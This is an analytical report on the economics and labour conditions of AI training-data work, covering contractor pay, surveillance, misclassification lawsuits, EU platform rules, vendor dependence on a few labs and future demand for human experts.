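| Control over the work | Little, because the client sets the rules | Some choice of hours, but time targets and tracking software | Choose the task and can change its grader |
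| Exposure to harm | Violent and sexual material | Close surveillance, sometimes disturbing material | Pressure to finish tasks, no known cases of traumatic material |

The last column is the least certain because it relies on Mechanize's own recruitment material. Journalists have interviewed many more people in the other two groups.

### From an hourly rate to a year's income

An hourly rate is a poor guide to a contractor's annual earnings. Someone who earned Mercor's average of $86 an hour for 2,080 hours would make about $179,000 a year. But by Brendan Foody's figures, Mercor's roughly 30,000 regular contractors averaged about six hours a week in the second quarter of 2026, which at $86 an hour would be about $29,000 a year each. The Star reports that Mercor pays the same number of people more than $4 million a day, which implies about $49,000 a year each. Either the average rate has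 risen well above $86 or the two sources count hours and people differently. Both estimates assume that the same people work all year. If contractors come and go, more people share the money and each earns less on average.

A contractor who works 20 hours a week at $50 an hour would earn $52,000 over a full year. If gaps between projects leave only 30 weeks with work, the income falls to $30,000. If a fifth of the remaining hours go on unpaid training and meetings, it falls to $24,000, or $40 for each hour worked. An American contractor also pays about 15% of earnings in Social Security and Medicare taxes, twice the share an employee pays. A contractor paid $86 an hour would need 67 paid hours every week of the year to match Mechanize's base salary.

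Unpaid time matters most to people on low rates. For AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers contacted more than 200 data workers on four continents and interviewed over 50 in depth, including contractors for Scale's platform Outlier and for its competitors. One of them, John, lived in Brighton and was about to start a doctorate in literature. Outlier offered him $15 an hour, a few cents above the British minimum wage at the time. In three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, so he earned at most $540, or $180 a month and $11.25 an hour including the training.

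Other Outlier workers estimated that, counting unpaid time, they earned about $4 an hour in Portugal, less than $5 in the United States and $7 in Germany. These are individual guesses from workers the reporters did not choose at random, so they show that very low pay occurs but not how common it is. AlgorithmWatch also cites a 2022 study of platform workers in poorer countries, who worked an average of 22.7 hours a week, of which 7.8, or about a third, were unpaid. Someone who is unpaid for a third of their hours has to earn 50% more than the minimum wage per paid hour to average the minimum wage across all hours.

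Gaps between projects hurt professionals too. Ruth Fowler, a screenwriter, turned to AI training when television work dried up. Between February and April 2026, companies hired her for seven projects on four platforms and ended her work on all of them, according to an extract from her essay in Longreads (2026). In *I Work in Hollywood*, she describes a project that was supposed to provide 20 hours a week for two months but gave her 10 hours a week for two weeks. She got about 20 of the roughly 170 hours she had expected, and no hourly rate a screenwriter could realistically get would have made up for the rest.

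### Why projects stop and pay falls

Josh Dzieza, who had tried labelling clothes on Remotasks in 2023, interviewed more than 30 workers for a later feature in The Verge. Most asked him to use pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. People with complaints may have been more willing to talk, so the interviews cannot show what share of contractors are unhappy. Dzieza also spoke to people who had managed data companies, who explained why the work is so irregular.

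A lab might find that its model is weak at chemistry and ask a vendor for chemists. The chemists produce one batch of data, and the work stops while the lab trains on it and checks the result. The lab may then ask for something slightly different, such as organic chemistry only, and the vendor drops the other chemists. Or the lab may already have enough data, or choose another vendor. A senior employee of one data company told Dzieza that labs tell vendors little about their plans, so vendors tell their workers little too.

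Tasks often take longer under the new instructions, so the vendor's costs exceed the estimate it gave the lab. The vendor can protect its margin by lowering the hourly rate or demanding faster work. Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed reported one or both.

A retail expert was paid to invent requests that a model would fail at. Her target time fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half. Chris, who used to write for reality television, stopped the clock when he exceeded his target and kept working unpaid because he feared losing the job. If a task takes five hours and the worker records three and a half, a rate of $50 an hour is really $35. The vendor's records then make the target look achievable, which makes it harder for anyone else to get more time.

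In November 2025 Mercor ended a project on which about 5,000 people were tagging Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. Managers had said it would last until the end of the year. Mercor then invited the workers to a new project, called Nova, which turned out to be the same job at $16 an hour. Wilkins's *Short Changed* also describes the company ending thousands of contracts and restarting the work at lower rates, and quotes one worker who stayed for the income "even if it's demoralizing".

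Mercor justified the lower rate by pointing to steadier work and higher limits on weekly hours, according to AI Productivity's *Mercor's $10B Business*. That could leave some workers better off, but earning the same at $16 an hour as at $21 takes 31% more hours, or over 39 a week for someone who used to work 30. On cancellations in general, the company told Fowler that it gives workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change". Its spokesperson Heidi Hagberg told Dzieza that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job from project work.

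That reply is consistent with Mercor's contracts, which promise no hours, but it does not explain why managers gave workers specific hours and end dates that the company could not guarantee. Recruiting too many people also costs Mercor little, because an AI program conducts the interviews and contractors cost nothing while they wait. The surplus lets the company fill orders quickly, but it also means that tasks can run out within minutes. Dzieza's interviewees described leaving dinner or staying up late to claim tasks before others did.

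Workers on Surge's platform, Data Annotation, may lose their jobs without being told. They log in and find no tasks, which happens so often that they call it "the dash of death". One man with a master's degree in divinity had been teaching voice models to answer with the right emotion. When his tasks disappeared, the support button had stopped working too, and he never found out why.

### Trackers, secrecy and disturbing material

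At Mercor, software called Insightful records contractors' computer activity. If Chris, a contractor, did not type for a few minutes, a message asked whether he had been working, and the company could deduct time that the software classed as unproductive. Such software can record time spent reading a difficult document or thinking about a rubric as idle. Mimi, a screenwriter and single mother, objected that she could not charge for time spent going to the toilet or stretching an aching back. Moneywise relays similar complaints from contractors, including one who felt "treated like cattle".

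Vendors have a reason to monitor contractors, because customers pay for human judgement and some contractors secretly use chatbots. But tight deadlines encouraged the retail expert with the shrinking targets to cheat. She turned to ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot only when she could no longer finish in time, and she switched off Insightful, the monitoring software, before using them.

Outlier also uses automatic timers. Workers who exceed the time limit can often continue at a reduced rate, but on some projects they get nothing if they exceed a second limit. A worker in North Carolina lost the pay for a whole task this way. Outlier suspended an Indian worker's account for an unspecified policy breach and did not pay the $20–30 the worker had earned. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer specific questions about such cases.

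On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. Its *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) alleges that the company breaks the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026) relays a Reuters report with the details. Up to 19 trackers on Scale's Outlier platform record workers' keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that someone could turn the resulting file into a video of the whole session. Workers must also send identity documents and a video of their face to an outside company, Persona, and noyb objects that these checks recur without explanation.

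Scale rejected the allegations the next day. It said it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them (Popular AI, 2026, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*). No regulator had found any wrongdoing by early November. Scale's reply may not settle the matter, because European law requires consent to be freely given, and anyone who refuses the trackers cannot do the work. Scale could also rely on another legal ground, such as the need to check hours, but it would then have to show that it needs so much detail.

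Contractors usually do not know which lab they are working for, although vendors know a lot about them. Confidentiality agreements let contractors describe their work to future employers only in vague terms. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that this secrecy keeps pay down because people cannot charge more for experience they are unable to prove. A Mechanize engineer also works on private tasks, but can put a job title and an employer on a CV.

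The worst known psychological harm is among outsourced workers. Moderators in Kenya who worked for Meta through an outsourcing firm, and workers at the same firm who labelled abusive text so that ChatGPT would avoid it, told Perrigo that the work had left them with diagnoses of post-traumatic stress disorder. Marketplace contractors can also encounter such material. Outlier workers have sued Scale, alleging that it had them write prompts about violence and abuse without adequate psychological support. In a suit against Mercor, one contractor says he learned only after accepting a project that he had to record sexually explicit scripts, and that he risked losing access to the platform if he left. An outsourcing firm that moderates content at least knows in advance that its staff will need support, whereas a marketplace worker may accept a project with a vague description and discover what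 it involves while working alone at home.

### Why people take the work

Some people do well. A playwright told Dzieza about making $10,000 a month, in a passage that Longreads quotes. A chemist also found work demonstrating poker and singing. Two of Dzieza's interviewees, Chris and Katya, enjoyed their first Mercor projects. People who joined Mercor early generally said it paid better than its rivals and provided human supervisors who answered questions. Katya left her job search to write rubrics and said it was "like having a real job", but the project ended days later.

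Others value being able to work at home at any hour. Outlier attracts many women who are raising children alone or caring for relatives. Mira Wallis, who studies data workers at Humboldt University in Berlin, described a woman who listed all the drawbacks of platform work but said she still knew she was free. Wallis says many of these workers struggle to combine paid work with care, and for some it is the best of several bad options. A flexible contract suits someone who wants ten hours of work a week and can manage without it, but someone who needs the money for rent has to be available all the time.

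Many contractors come from trades in which AI has already cut demand for their work. Futurism relays Wall Street Journal interviews with two of them. Katie Williams, a video editor who had captioned and rated clips for six months, joked that she was training AI to take her job. Peter Valdes-Dapena, a car journalist who lost his job in 2024 and now criticises AI-written articles for Mercor, reasoned that the technology would advance whether or not he took part. Their decisions to take the work show only that it was better than their alternatives at the time.

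### Is low-paid data work ending?

Besiroglu and colleagues at Mechanize argued in *Sweatshop data is over* (2025) that full-time specialists would replace low-skilled contractors as the main source of useful training data. But Milagros Miceli, who leads a research unit on data work at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, told Perrigo, "We don't observe the workforce of data workers, in the classical sense, decreasing," and said it was growing.

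According to Miceli, the same people move between kinds of task. Someone in Kenya or the Philippines may have moderated posts, then labelled pictures, and now check whether a finished AI system works as planned. Meta and TikTok still hired thousands of people to remove harmful content, a job software had not fully taken over. Perrigo agreed with Mechanize that the large sums had moved to expert data, but disagreed that the cheaper work had disappeared.

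Both claims can be true, because one is about money and the other about people. A lab that spends $1 million on lawyers at $100 an hour buys 10,000 hours. If it also spends $100,000 on labellers at $2 an hour, it buys another 50,000 hours. The lawyers would receive about 91% of the money and work about 17% of the hours.

Neither Miceli nor Mechanize gave a count of workers. Miceli made her observation in July 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since then. Researchers who study data workers may also be slow to notice those who have left the trade. But later events fit her account better than Mechanize's. In November 2025 Mercor, which presents itself as a company of experts, had thousands of people tagging videos for $16–21 an hour. According to the complaints of October 2026, Outlier had more than 900,000 freelancers, although that total probably includes many with little or no work.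 Nobody has published the headcounts over several years that would show whether low-paid work is growing or shrinking.

Small expert companies offer much better conditions to the people they hire. Mechanize pays an engineer for the whole week, including the days spent finding out that a grader was unfair. A contractor on a fixed time target might have to repair a grader like that without pay. Mechanize's engineers still work under pressure, because the company judges them mainly by how many tasks they finish.

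Environment companies have few employees. Kourabi and Patel's count of these companies suggests roughly 800 in total (40 companies with 20 people each), less than 3% of the number who regularly work for Mercor. Many of these companies also rely on contractors.

A labeller in Nairobi is unlikely to move into one of these jobs, because Mechanize tests applicants on building and explaining software, and someone who has spent years drawing boxes around cars has had no chance to learn that at work. If small companies took orders away from marketplaces, average pay in the industry might rise simply because low-paid workers had dropped out of the average. So far, there is no sign that the small companies have changed conditions for workers elsewhere, for better or worse.

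### California's three-part test

Marketplaces treat the people who produce their data as independent contractors, so they do not owe them overtime, breaks or unemployment insurance. Misclassification means giving this status to someone whom the law counts as an employee. Most of the lawsuits are in California, where the law presumes that a worker is an employee and the company has to prove otherwise. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, an article by a law firm that represents employees, sets out the three conditions, known as the ABC test:

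- A: the worker is free from the company's control, both in the contract and in practice.
- B: the work is outside the company's usual business.
- C: the worker already runs an independent business of the same kind.

The worker is an employee unless the company proves all of these conditions. A hypothetical chemist in Sacramento writes rubrics for a marketplace for 15 hours a week. She chose the project, sets her own hours and may stop whenever she likes. The marketplace would cite this as proof of condition A. Mercor, for example, says contractors on its platform "choose when and how much to work". But the marketplace also sets her rate, limits her weekly hours, tells her in detail how to write a rubric and records her screen. If managers also require her to attend meetings, or threaten to remove her for working slowly, she has little of that freedom in practice. A judge could reasonably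 decide condition A either way, depending on what happened on her project.

Condition B is harder for the marketplace to meet. It could describe itself as a technology company that introduces experts to customers, which would put a chemist's work outside its business. That description fit Mercor better when it found programmers for startups and let the customer manage them. Mercor now mostly sells finished tasks at a fixed price, and the chemist makes part of the product. A marketplace looks less like an agency that makes introductions as it takes more responsibility for the finished data, so a vendor that answers the "body shop" charge by stressing how carefully it designs and checks its data may be helping the workers who sue it.

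Even a chemist with her own consultancy might not count as independent under condition C, because her clients pay for advice about chemistry, whereas the marketplace pays her to write rubrics for AI models. Lawyers for Mercor's contractors call this an entirely new kind of work, which the company teaches and which people can do only on its platform. That is slightly overstated, because other marketplaces buy rubrics too. Still, signing up with three marketplaces is not obviously the same as running a business, particularly if each sets the price.

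California exempts some professions from the ABC test, including licensed lawyers and accountants who are practising their profession. Judges instead apply an older test, Borello, which weighs many factors and is easier for companies to pass. Whether a lawyer who writes rubrics is practising law is debatable, so the attorneys earning $400 an hour could be classified differently from the chemist.

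Employee status would help low-paid workers most. Mercor cut its rate to $16, which is below California's minimum wage and would be illegal to pay an employee there. A supervisor wrote that the company would not "actively hire" in states with a higher minimum but that people already on the project could continue. The chemist, who earns far more, would mainly gain paid training and breaks, and her employer would pay half of her payroll taxes. If all of Mercor's experts were American employees, the employer's half of these taxes alone would take about $5 of the $33 that Mercor keeps from each $100 invoice. However, an employer can hire people by the hour without guaranteeing any hours, so winning the case would not end the gaps between projects.

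### The lawsuits

The case against Scale has gone furthest. Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker, sued in December 2024. He alleges that Scale recruited people with promises of $25–40 an hour and then used an algorithm to reduce or deny payments, according to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). He also alleges that software took regular screenshots, and that Scale cut pay when tasks exceeded its time estimates and moved people to lower-paying projects without notice. Another worker sued in January 2025 over unpaid overtime and breaks.

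Scale denied liability but agreed to pay $12.5 million. The settlement covers everyone who worked as a contributor while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026, including people hired through the staffing firm HireArt. The San Francisco court has given it preliminary approval, and workers can object before a judge makes a final decision. Because the parties settled before trial, no judge ruled on whether the workers were employees.

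The settlement is small for Scale, equal to a little over two days of the $2 billion in revenue that the company reportedly expected for 2025. The number of people it covers is not public, but if 10,000 people shared it equally, each would get $1,250 before lawyers' fees. People who lost more pay may get more. King & Siegel see the payment as a sign that Scale feared the ABC test, but companies also settle to avoid the cost of a trial, and the firm makes its money from such cases.

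The money does not change how Scale treats its workers from now on. In another recent Californian case, which the city of San Francisco brought on behalf of delivery drivers, a gig staffing company agreed both to pay $2.3 million and to treat all its workers in the state as employees, according to Law360's *Staffing App Will Pay $2.3M, Treat Drivers As Employees*. A public authority can insist on a change in business practice, whereas former workers and their lawyers usually have more reason to accept money.

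Plaintiffs in a separate federal suit from October 2024 accuse Scale, Outlier and HireArt of dismissing more than 500 workers without the 60 days' notice that the law requires for mass layoffs. This claim also depends on the workers being employees, because the notice rules do not protect independent contractors.

Surge faces a misclassification suit similar to McKinney's. Workers filed three class actions against Mercor in the six months before Dzieza's 2026 article, accusing it of "extraordinary control" over people it calls independent. Mercor has said publicly that the work is project-based and can pause or end at any time as the client's needs change. That may explain the interruptions, but it does not satisfy any of the three conditions, since a company can also hire employees for a single project. A ruling against either company would affect Handshake and every other marketplace that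 uses contractors in California.

Even if workers won a clear victory, marketplaces might move the work elsewhere instead of improving it. Glenn Danas, a lawyer whose firm, Clarkson, is suing Mercor and several other platforms, compares data workers with Uber drivers. A driver has to be in the same city as the passengers, so a city or state can regulate the job. For most rubrics, a marketplace can recruit someone in another state or country. That would be harder for work that needs a Californian lawyer or an American tax accountant.

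### New rules in the European Union

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, passed in 2024, required member states to put its rules into national law by 2 December 2026. *Data Laws at Work* (2025), an article in the Yale Law Journal, credits the directive, the privacy regulation and the AI Act with making the Union a leader in digital rights for platform workers. The directive covers online work as well as driving and deliveries. It applies to anyone who does platform work in the Union, even if the company is based elsewhere.

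Its rule on employment resembles California's but demands more of the worker at the start. In California the company has to prove all three conditions, whereas a worker in Vienna first has to show facts that point to direction and control by the platform, as Austrian law defines them. Time targets, screen recording and compulsory instructions could all count. The law then presumes employment unless the platform disproves it. For contracts that began before the deadline, the presumption applies only from 2 December 2026, so it does not by itself give anyone back pay for earlier years.

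The rules on automated management may matter more, because most of them also protect people who really are self-employed. A platform may not collect data while someone is not working, or process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, and it has to explain how its automated systems monitor people and make decisions about them. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account. The worker can demand written reasons and request a review, and the platform has to answer that request within two weeks. Under these rules, a platform could no longer lawfully dismiss someone in the Union by leaving them with an empty screen and a support button that doesn't work. Platforms also have to let workers contact each other privately, which Mercor prevented on the Nova project by switching off direct messages.

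The directive would not necessarily ban Outlier's 19 trackers, because they record people during paid work, which it allows within limits. It also allows a platform to check that a worker's face matches their own identity document. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (2026) describes the dispute over these practices as one about spying, and regulators will have to judge it mainly under the older privacy law. The directive does not set a wage or guarantee hours, and it gives no rights to a labeller in Kenya who works for a European customer.

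A directive binds governments, so workers normally rely on the national law that implements it. In a country that missed the deadline for implementation, a contractor generally cannot use the directive itself against a private company such as Scale. Even where the law is in force, someone has to bring the first case, and a person who earns $180 a month from a platform has little reason to pay a lawyer. The directive therefore also lets workers' representatives, such as trade unions, bring proceedings on their behalf.

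## Dependence on a few buyers and the future demand for human experts

About five companies buy most of the training data, so a change of plan at one of them can end projects that thousands of people work on and threaten the vendor's survival. Employment law can change how a marketplace treats its contractors, but it cannot replace the work lost when a lab stops ordering data.

Appen, an Australian company and one of the oldest in the business, got 80% of its revenue from Microsoft, Apple, Meta, Google and Amazon. *Feeding the machine* reports that its stock market value fell 97%, from more than $4.3 billion in August 2020 to below $130 million by December 2025. Demand for data grew enormously over those years, but it moved to new kinds of data and other vendors. Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, writes that Appen has since turned increasingly to Chinese model developers, and that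 customers of other data companies have also cut their spending from time to time.

Mercor depends on the same kind of customer. In the first half of 2026, about 91% of its revenue ($559 million of $614 million) came from developers of general-purpose models. Brendan Foody has compared his company's position to the chip maker Nvidia's, which gets 61% of its revenue from four customers. Mercor's position is weaker, because Nvidia dominates its market, while the big labs already use several data vendors and can quickly move their orders.

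Mercor has told investors that start-ups and large ordinary companies will bring in more revenue than model developers by 2028, and that the developers' share will fall below a third by 2030. Its fundraising documents already list the bank Citi, the investment firm Blue Owl and the payments company Ramp as customers. For the developers' share to fall to a third without them spending less, other customers would have to spend twice as much as the developers do. At early 2026 levels, that means raising their half-yearly spending twentyfold, from $55 million to $1.1 billion. If the developers doubled their own spending in the meantime, the increase would have to be fortyfold.

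### Which kind of company is more exposed

Most companies that sell RL environments have one to three customers, so losing one can cost them a third of their revenue or all of it. Their costs also fall more slowly than a marketplace's when revenue drops. Suppose a marketplace and a small expert company each make a profit of $8 on every $100 of revenue. The marketplace pays $67 to contractors and $25 for staff and other fixed costs. The small company has no contractors and spends $92, mostly on salaries. Each then loses a customer that provided a third of its revenue.

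| | Marketplace | Small expert company |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue after the loss | $67 | $67 |
| Payments to contractors | $45 | none |
| Salaries and other fixed costs | $25 | $92 |
| Result | loss of $3 | loss of $25 |

The marketplace does better because its contractors bear $22 of the lost revenue. The small company has to either dismiss specialists whose experience is its main asset or keep paying them while it looks for another customer. Some marketplaces have less of this protection. Handshake employs about 800 experts full time, according to 虎嗅网, and would have to keep paying them during a gap in work.

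On the other hand, a small company needs little business to survive. Fifteen people on $300,000 each cost $4.5 million a year. Barber and Denain heard of contracts worth six or seven figures a quarter, and one contract for $1.2 million a quarter would cover that payroll. A small company may also find a lab that wants to hire the whole team, as Google did with Mechanize. Mercor is better protected against losing one customer, but it is too big for one new contract to replace a large customer. A small company can recover more easily if it has enough cash to last a few months.

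### Meta's stake in Scale

A lab may leave a vendor even when the data is good if it doesn't trust the vendor to keep its orders secret. An order for 1,000 tasks on Japanese tax law reveals that the lab's model is weak in that field and that the lab means to improve it. The finished tasks would also help a competitor train its own model.

Scale lost customers' trust in June 2025, when Meta bought 49% of the company and hired its chief executive. Google, then Scale's largest customer, planned to leave because it feared that Meta would learn Google's secrets, according to a Reuters report cited in the blog post *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*. The post argues that "neutrality is now part of the product". Other labs also left, and Handshake's chief executive saw demand triple overnight.

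This fear could do damage even if Meta never obtained a rival's data. Meta held less than half of Scale's shares, but some of Scale's staff had moved to Meta's AI group and still knew what other labs had ordered. Google's deal with Mechanize may raise a similar but smaller problem. Any Mechanize engineers who worked on tasks for other labs know where those labs' models fail, and some of Mechanize's staff have now joined a competitor of those labs.

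Some of Scale's customers came back. In September 2025 its interim chief executive, Jason Droege, said that it was still working with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The company also said that its data business had grown every month since the Meta deal. But in January 2026 Kourabi and Patel wrote that Scale retained some data contracts but no longer served the labs to the same extent. These statements can both be true, because a business that lost half its revenue and then grew by 5% a month would still be a third below its old level after six months. Each lab's current spending with Scale is not public.

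### The attack on Mercor

Mercor lost Meta's business for a different reason. On 30 March 2026 a hacking group called Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of the company's data. According to Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, the data allegedly included contractors' profiles and personal information, recordings of their interviews, and source code. A non-exclusive copy was reportedly on sale for $1 million. Mercor was then paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, so a rival lab could have bought months of their work for less than Mercor paid them all in a day.

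Meta suspended its projects with Mercor within days, reportedly because the stolen files might show how it develops its models. It is still unclear how much of the labs' data the hackers took. Kannegieter argues that such thefts could discourage companies from paying for high-quality data, since competitors who paid nothing would benefit too, and that the American government should therefore help vendors with security. The breach may also have exposed contractors' Social Security numbers, and some contractors are suing.

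By July Meta had not resumed its work with Mercor, and an article on 虎嗅网 in early November mentioned the suspension without reporting that it had ended. Even so, Mercor's annualised revenue reached $2 billion in June, three months after the attack, and investors doubled its valuation in November. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, writes that the breach "cost it Meta", but no other lab has publicly left Mercor.

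The labs may have been more forgiving of Mercor than of Scale because a vendor can fix its security, whereas Scale's largest shareholder will keep competing with Scale's customers. They may also have found that nobody else could supply as many experts at short notice.

The attack is also relevant to choosing between large and small vendors. A marketplace shows parts of each order to hundreds or thousands of contractors and stores several labs' projects in one place, so a single theft can expose them all. A company with 20 employees holds fewer secrets and has fewer people who could leak them. However, it may have no full-time security staff, and a lab that buys from a dozen such companies has to worry about security at each one.

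### Many vendors, a few, or an in-house team

Labs have responded to these risks in different ways. The first four rows of the table give Kourabi and Patel's view of the American labs in January 2026, parts of which they present as belief. The other rows come from a data vendor interviewed by 虎嗅网 for its article in early November.

| Buyer | How it gets its data |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Buys from more than a dozen environment companies, often as their first customer |
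| OpenAI | Buys from fewer vendors but spends more in total, and is building an in-house team |
| Google DeepMind | Lets separate research teams buy what they need |
| xAI | Has employed its own "AI tutors" since it was founded |
| DeepSeek | Has created jobs for specialist data buyers |
| Moonshot | Rarely buys from outside |
| ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba | Bought more from outside in 2026 than before |

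Anthropic's approach keeps prices down. It gives new companies exclusive contracts and sometimes advises them on how to build environments, so they soon compete with each other. A lively market also attracts investors, who in effect pay part of Anthropic's bill when they fund start-ups that sell below cost. To make so many suppliers easier to manage, Anthropic requires most of them to use particular technical frameworks and has built a platform for dealing with them. Common frameworks also make vendors easier to replace. A small company may exist because of Anthropic and still have little power to negotiate with it.

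OpenAI wants to stop paying vendors' margins. As a rough example, suppose a lab spends $100 million a year on accounting data through a marketplace that keeps a third. The lab could spend up to $33 million on its own recruiters, managers and software before an in-house team became more expensive. That would pay for about 110 people at $300,000 each. If the lab needs only $10 million of data from geologists, the marketplace keeps $3.3 million, enough to pay 11 people, who would have little to do once the project ended. A lab should therefore take over large, steady orders first and leave small or occasional ones to vendors.

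Confidentiality and staffing speed matter as well as cost when a lab chooses between a vendor and in-house work. A founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing", partly because it keeps a lab's training priorities confidential. Another said that labs use large vendors mainly because "they have the guys", meaning that the vendors can staff a project faster than a lab could hire.

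### What labs can most easily do themselves

Labs have an advantage in software and AI research because they already employ experts in both. They can also run pipelines that turn old code into tasks, and learn from people who use their products. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, builds training tasks from its users' work. Google owns programs such as Docs and Sheets, so it doesn't need anyone to build copies of them, and its product managers can see how hundreds of millions of people use them. Kourabi and Patel think internal politics have kept Google from making full use of these advantages.

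AI labs can work directly with the companies whose software they want their agents to use. Anthropic works with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI works with Shopify and Stripe. Barber and Denain think these partners probably help create environments or tasks, which would leave less work for start-ups that sell imitations of their software.

Small expert companies mostly sell coding tasks and copies of software, which are close to what labs can make themselves. This makes them much easier to replace than a marketplace that can find 50 petroleum lawyers one month and 50 intensive-care nurses the next, even if the small companies' work is better. But coding has also been the field with the most demand, so there may be enough work for both the labs and their suppliers for some time.

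A lab that could do the work in-house may still buy from outside. At some Chinese internet companies, researchers who publish papers win promotions, while those who spend months improving data struggle to prove what they achieved. As a result, an insider told 虎嗅网, nobody wants to lead the work on data for language models. A purchasing manager gave two further reasons to use vendors. Chips are hard to get, so a company that has already approved a large data budget may as well spend it. Companies also prefer to have a vendor collect data that raises copyright or privacy problems, to distance themselves from those problems.

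### Chinese vendors and American sales to China

China's own data vendors have grown quickly in 2026. The best known is UniPat, whose founder, Li Kuan, used to work on Alibaba's Qwen models. In September, when UniPat was less than a year old, it was reportedly negotiating a $300 million investment at a valuation of $2.5 billion. One of its products tests models on 106 tasks in 23 business programs. Another vendor, Humanlaya, buys the emails, chats and records of bankrupt companies that had about 100 people at their peak, and uses them to build simulated offices where models can practise. Copula Lab, whose founders came from the model developer MiniMax, is working on long financial tasks in Chinese.

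UniPat's valuation is about eight times what all Chinese labs together spend on high-end data in a year, if 虎嗅网's upper estimate of two billion yuan is right. Its investors must expect either that this spending will rise steeply or that UniPat will sell abroad. They reportedly include Alibaba and Tencent, which both train their own models. ByteDance competes with both companies, so it may be as reluctant to tell UniPat about its model's weaknesses as Google was to tell Scale.

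With so few buyers, knowing the right person can matter more than making good data. Several people in the Chinese industry told 虎嗅网 that connections are a vendor's only real protection from competitors. A few suppliers learn first what a lab will need next month, and they can start looking for experts two weeks before anyone else. Some vendors have reportedly promised shares to people who influence a lab's purchases.

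Others grew by putting questions to leading foreign models and selling the step-by-step reasoning they produced. Insiders do not expect that business to last, because labs can do the same themselves and the foreign companies are restricting access. Another account, *The data industry is still immature*, reports that Chinese labs find the vendors' quality poor and usually prefer to build environments in-house. The three largest internet companies are now buying more from outside vendors, which suggests that this preference has weakened or that they need more than they can build.

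American vendors compete for the same customers. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these environments greatly improved two of the labs' models. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Moonshot rarely buys from outside, although a few purchases could have had a large effect. In November 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk named nine vendors that had worked for Chinese labs, including Mercor, Surge, Turing and AfterQuery. EconoTimes reported that ChinaTalk had seen data indicating that Mercor sold software engineering environments to Alibaba, but the evidence on the other companies varied.

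In early December, a founder of Scale and Ali Ansari, the head of the rival vendor micro1, publicly criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers. According to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, a Russian summary of a Forbes report, Foody confirmed that Mercor has such customers but said they provide less than 1% of its revenue, and he denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. At June's rate of revenue, 1% is $20 million a year, so if the six largest Chinese labs really spend $500 million a year with American vendors, at least 96% of it must go to Mercor's competitors.

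Mercor hopes to win more of this business through the Asian office it plans to open in 2027. One risk is that the American government stops such sales, which *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) argues it can already do under existing law. Mercor would lose little of its current revenue, but the office would lose much of its purpose and UniPat would face less competition. The greater risk is that an American lab objects to sharing a vendor with its Chinese rivals. Mercor would then risk losing a large customer to serve one that is still small.

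### Will better models need less human data?

Diversifying helps a vendor only if buyers still need human experts. In the long term, the labs aim to build a model that can do most economically valuable work, and such a model should be able to apply what it learns in one field to another. After training on mathematics and accounting, it should be able to complete a tax return without practising on every state's tax rules. Better models can also write and check more of their own training tasks. If the labs are right, "as performance goes up, the need for human data goes down", in the words of Daniel Kang, who studies data science at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign.

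Kang told *Feeding the machine* in December 2025 that the opposite seemed to be happening. Labs were spending more on data than ever, and datasets made for increasingly narrow uses were improving their models. He predicted that high-quality human data in each field would become the main limit on progress. AI would then resemble earlier technologies such as the steam engine. A company that wanted to automate a job would have to buy data for it, and more whenever the job changed.

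The two views differ mainly on how far training in one field carries over to others. Foody says that reinforcement learning has a "limited generalization radius", so labs have to test and train for each thing they care about. Edwin Chen claims that training on simulated office work improved a model's coding, which suggests that skills carry over more widely. Both men sell data, and neither has published enough evidence to settle the question.

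A simple formula shows what else matters:

expert hours = number of fields × tasks per field × hours per task.

Suppose labs train models in 50 fields, with 2,000 tasks in each and ten hours of expert work per task, for a total of one million hours. Better models then learn a field from 1,000 tasks, and agents halve the expert's time on each. The same 50 fields take only 250,000 hours, so labs would have to expand to 200 fields to keep the experts equally busy. That is possible, since Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States and each includes many jobs. But if the hours per field fell by three quarters again, labs would need 800 fields to stay at a million hours. Kang's view holds only if new uses appear, or old ones change, at least as fast as models learn to work with less help.

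Announcing Mercor's latest funding, Foody argues that demand will keep growing because models don't know how professionals do a task or how a particular company wants it done. The second gap creates less need for training data than it seems to, because a capable model can read a company's written rules. It doesn't need 1,000 practice tasks to learn that a company won't pay for the minibar if the expenses policy says so. Human experts are needed more when a rule is unwritten or takes judgement to follow well.

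Mercor's own customer service shows how both views could be partly right. Its staff answer the questions that an AI agent cannot, then update the agent's rubrics so that it can handle similar questions next time. The staff should therefore have less work over time. But when Mercor changes something, such as how it pays contractors, new questions will arrive and the staff will have to write new criteria. How much work remains depends on how quickly the company changes and how quickly the agent learns.

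### What happened in 2026

Revenue in 2026 supports Kang's view, since better models have not so far reduced what labs spend. Mercor's annualised revenue more than doubled in the first half of the year, while models improved a great deal. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Handshake's annualised revenue from AI training nearly doubled between January and April. Some of this growth may have come at other vendors' expense, but Snorkel, Fleet and AfterQuery were growing too.

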